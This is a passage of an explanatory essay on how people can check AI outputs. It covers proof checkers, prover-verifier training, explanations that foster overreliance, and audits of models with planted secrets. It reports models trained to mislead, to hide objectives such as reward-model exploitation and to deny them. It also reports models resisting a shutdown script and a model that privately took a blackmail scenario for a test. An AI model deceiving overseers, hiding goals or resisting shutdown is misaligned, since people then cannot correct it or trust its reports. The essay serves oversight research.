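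The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to know why, because she will read the prose argument, which perhaps nobody has checked. She may also be unable to follow it. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. So even when a machine-checked proof establishes a result that people couldn't reach before, it may not give them an idea they can use elsewhere.

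An argument also can't help people check a claim if they can't see it. In late October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins much of physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Arguments that people have to check

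Few questions outside mathematics and computing have answers that a program like Lean can check, so people have to judge a model's argument themselves. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make this easier in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder to follow, so they trained a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others.

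The verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging solutions from the prover that had learned to deceive. The method makes honest arguments easier to check, but it also produces a model that is good at writing misleading ones.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues found that training models on human approval made them more convincing but no better at the tasks. People given a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often after this training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

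Even without such training, a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the answer was no more accurate.

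In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether factual claims were true. Those who read a model's explanation were about as accurate as those who read passages from a search, and they were faster. But they tended to follow the explanation even when it was wrong. Showing people the model's case for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they were still not significantly more accurate than those who read the search passages.

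These results are consistent with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. Readers can check a source or look into a contradiction, but additional fluent text mostly adds claims they have to take on trust. The archivist should therefore look up when the town built the street, even if the model writes well about forgeries.

### Teaching through dialogue

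The people in these experiments were all judging answers, and they might do better if the model first taught them what it has learned. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that language models do this in conversation. The model would infer what a learner already understands, choose the next step accordingly, and clarify points without being asked. They call this "agentic interpretability" and contrast it with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

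One of their examples is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a grandmaster understands sacrifices but has trouble with complex positional play, then design suitable puzzles, explain each idea in small steps and answer questions. The four grandmasters who studied the real AlphaZero's lines could not ask questions about them.

Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to measure whether such teaching works. Researchers could test whether the learner can predict how the model would classify new examples, which measures how well she understands the model. They could also test whether she gets better at the task itself, for instance whether her Elo rating rises, which measures whether what she learned is useful. She could improve even if the model's explanations weren't faithful, just as a coach can improve a player's game with reasons that differ from the coach's own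 instincts.

The method depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the learner, and they consider inspective methods better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's activations while it explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. A contradiction would not prove deception, however, because a model can also be mistaken about how it works, as Claude was with addition.

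Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples but no experiments, which they explain would be hard to run. The learner's replies shape each lesson, so researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or isolate what made it work. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners while developing the method, but the final test has to involve people. It should include new problems that learners solve without the model, because a fluent teacher can easily make people feel they have understood even when they haven't. If the aim is to help people check the model, some of the problems should be ones the model gets wrong.

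## Comparing extraction with stated reasoning on the same task

Most experiments have tested either extraction or stated reasoning, but not both. A fair comparison would give two groups of investigators the same model and the same question, with an answer that the judges know and the investigators don't. Both groups would have equal time, including any time spent building tools, and equal access to everything except the activations, which only one group could use. If only that group could also search the training data, nobody could tell whether the activations or the data had helped. A third group with no special tools would show how much competent investigators can find out without them.

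No published test meets all these conditions. The closest ones come from auditing research, in which researchers plant a fact or an aim in a language model, train the model to deny it, and see who can find it. Because of that training, asking the model directly mostly fails, so the tests compare tools that examine the model's internals with methods that need only its inputs and outputs.

### Finding planted secrets

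*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of this kind, run as a game. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result shows the value of greater access, but a team can find such an aim by searching the training data, without examining the model's activations.

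Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, separated the two routes more cleanly. They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it, one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and one answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing. A smaller language model, acting as the investigator, had to guess the secret from the output of one tool at a time. The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies a network's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which words the network would predict if it stopped there.

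When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best questioning methods let the investigator find the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Internal tools also helped with both, but less. Almost no method helped find the secret word. Internal tools did worse partly because a model can refuse to answer without first computing the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. On ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret, the investigator did clearly better with internal tools than by reading the conversation alone.

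Such a comparison can easily go wrong. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers had trained the secret-word models without any unrelated conversations, which left such strong traces in the activations that internal tools looked unrealistically effective. The researchers also ran the internal tools on the original model, which had never learned the secrets. There, the tools helped the investigator only on the encoded instructions, which the original model could partly decode.

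### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated them. In each attempt, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it made ten guesses at the end. It had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

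With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all questioning tools in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and they raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same methods without the second model's help made no difference. The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools |
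|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Questioning also had limits. On the hardest models, in the bottom row, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

Some internal tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but models then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

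In other cases the internal evidence helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Two of the questioning tools each led it to the answer in 15. However, questioning does not always work better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

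### Explaining a behaviour by changing the prompt

Investigators sometimes know what a model does but not why. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of tasks. This looked like self-preservation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its stated reasoning, the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its tasks, which suggested that it had received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The same change stopped the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

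They didn't need to examine any activations or assume that the stated reasoning was faithful. The reasoning gave them a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt.

Changing the prompt can also reveal a cause that the stated reasoning omits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model always gave one until they added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Comparing its answers to the two prompts showed the influence, but only because the researchers already suspected the line of code. A long conversation contains too many details to remove one by one, so a tool that examines the model's internals might help by suggesting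 which to try first.

### Tools that put activations into words

Researchers have recently built tools that describe activations in sentences. Early ones, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert the activations into a language model that usually has no special training for the task. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model learns from examples to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder symbols. Wherever a placeholder appears, the computer adds an activation list v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h:

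h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added vector as long as the existing activation vector h, whichever layer v came from.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the instructions another model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words just before or after the activations it was given. On the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had planted, it beat every earlier internal tool. For example, it found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the others. It matched or beat the best questioning methods on two of the three kinds of secret. But it often guessed wrong, and it gave an answer even when it had little evidence.

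Oracles need training questions with known answers. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic doesn't. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation list h into a description z. A second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and training lowers the loss

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt list. A sparse autoencoder does much the same with a list of features in place of the text. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Nothing in the loss requires the description to be true or even readable. It is readable mainly because both models first practised on summaries of ordinary text.

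Anthropic used the tool while testing Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a staged test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions suggested that it took the scenario for a test, although this never appeared in its stated reasoning. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers made scenarios more realistic to see whether such descriptions became rarer, and found that they did.

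They also reused the model from Marks and colleagues' game, this time with AI agents as investigators. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and some succeeded without the training data. Those successes are better evidence for internal access than the original game, since the agents could not have found the answer in the training documents.

### Reading the activations or guessing

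A description can be correct even if the tool did not get the answer from the activations. If the activations come from a sentence about the United States and the question is which currency the country uses, the tool may recognise the country and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this in several ways, first by giving a model only the text and the question. Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a LatentQA tool that was built from Llama 3.1 and given the activations. With Ministral, the model given only the text scored 68% and the tool scored 61%.

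They then trained a model on facts about invented people, with invented countries and favourite foods, and asked LatentQA tools about them. The tools got every answer wrong, because only the model under study had been trained on those facts. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the tool on the facts. It answered correctly between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question, whereas a tool that faithfully described the model's activations would have scored zero because the model didn't contain the facts.

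Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the test, giving each invented person a random mix of real foods, sports and countries. On open models, their oracles scored about 14%, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they scored 35%. So the newer tools do extract some information, but not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of nearby text as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

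Users of such a tool can run similar checks. They can see whether a model given only the prompt gives the same answer, feed the tool activations from a model that cannot know the fact, or intervene on the model's activations. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which a guess about the prompt would not explain.

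Specific details in the descriptions are often false. A text about Korean historical records can produce a description that names a chronicle the text never mentions. General themes are more often right, as are claims that recur at several positions in the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by having a language model reward accurate ones during a short final stage of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present even if the output doesn't mention it.

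### Asking a model what its activations contain

Bazzani and Mossing came closest to comparing extraction with direct questioning about information nobody had planted. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, texts by real people and asked for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of a student writing in English. They then asked it the same questions but replaced each text with descriptions of the model's activations at a few points in that text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when answering from the text, though the extra training of the tool that wrote the descriptions may account for some of the gain.

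Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either just by reading the text. Someone who wanted to know the student's native language would do better to ask a stronger model. That isn't possible when the model under study is already the best available, as is usually the case with machine-only knowledge.

Internal tools have done worse at predicting what a model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents a conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three agents, reading only the conversation, scored between 0.79 and 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5. None improved when given tools that read activations, and one got worse. An auditor who can rerun the model with the changed prompt doesn't have to predict the result.

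### What planted secrets leave out

In all the tests with planted secrets, somebody knew the answer. The secrets were words, instructions, attitudes and habits that people can easily describe, and the models could describe them too until they were trained not to. Questioning works well on such models because it only has to overcome a refusal. When only the model has the knowledge, it may not refuse to explain, but still be unable to put what it has learned into words. The tests therefore don't show whether extraction or questioning works better for knowledge that no person has.

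Tests on models trained to have one narrow behaviour may also make internal tools look more effective than they would be on ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out.

Researchers could come closer to a fair comparison by choosing open questions that an experiment will soon answer. One group would extract hypotheses from a scientific language model, a second would question the same model, and a third would work without it. All three would submit their hypotheses before the experiment began. The results would show which approach produced more true hypotheses for the same effort.

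### Choosing a check

Until someone runs such a comparison, it makes sense to choose a check that suits the output. The best check often doesn't depend on extraction or stated reasoning, though either can help people prepare it.

| Output | Check that serves best | What stated reasoning can add | What extraction can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | A proof checker such as Lean, with people reading the formal statement | The proof itself | Little |
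| A prediction that people can soon test | The test | A reason to expect the result, which may suggest a sharper test | Warning of shortcuts that the test should rule out |
| A diagnosis | A second test of the patient that doesn't involve the model | Findings that a doctor can confirm | Faults that affect many patients, such as reliance on one hospital's scanner |
| A prediction that nobody can test in time | The model's record on similar past cases, and any consequences that will appear sooner | Assumptions that people can examine | Signs that the model relies on something that may change |
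| An output from a model without language | An independent test of a rule extracted from the model | Nothing | The rule |

Suppose two research groups both propose that an unusually large share of short DNA fragments in the blood is a biomarker for liver scarring. The first group extracted the biomarker from a DNA model that can distinguish patients from healthy volunteers. The second got it from a language model, along with an argument that dying liver cells release shorter DNA fragments than blood cells do and citations to three papers.

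The DNA model belongs in the bottom row, so the first group has a rule but no reason for it. When a tube of blood stands too long, blood cells break open and release long DNA fragments, which lowers the share of short ones. If the volunteers' tubes waited longer than the patients', the model may have learned a shortcut, recognising the delay. The researchers can test this by splitting fresh samples in half, processing one half immediately and the other a day later. If the halves differ as much as patients and volunteers did, the original data can't support the biomarker.

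The second group should first check whether the papers exist and whether the studies they report had the same difference in handling. If the studies did, a well-reasoned argument based on them would repeat the error. But the group can also use the argument to derive a test that it could not get from the rule alone. If the short fragments come from liver cells, they should carry the methylation pattern of liver DNA, which a delay in the laboratory would not produce.

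Both groups then need the same decisive test, shown in the second row. It requires new patients and volunteers from another hospital, identical handling of every sample, and a threshold fixed in advance. If the biomarker passes, it no longer matters whether the extraction was faithful or whether the language model's argument reflected how it arrived at the idea. Even if the claim is that the biomarker appears ten years before the disease, the researchers can test it soon with stored blood from people whose later health is on record.

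A doctor who uses the biomarker has a different problem, because she has to check a patient's diagnosis. Suppose the biomarker flags 80% of people with scarring and 10% of people without it. If 5% of the people she tests have scarring, about 70% of the positive results will be false alarms. She can't identify the false alarms from the extracted rule or the argument, so she needs a scan or a biopsy.
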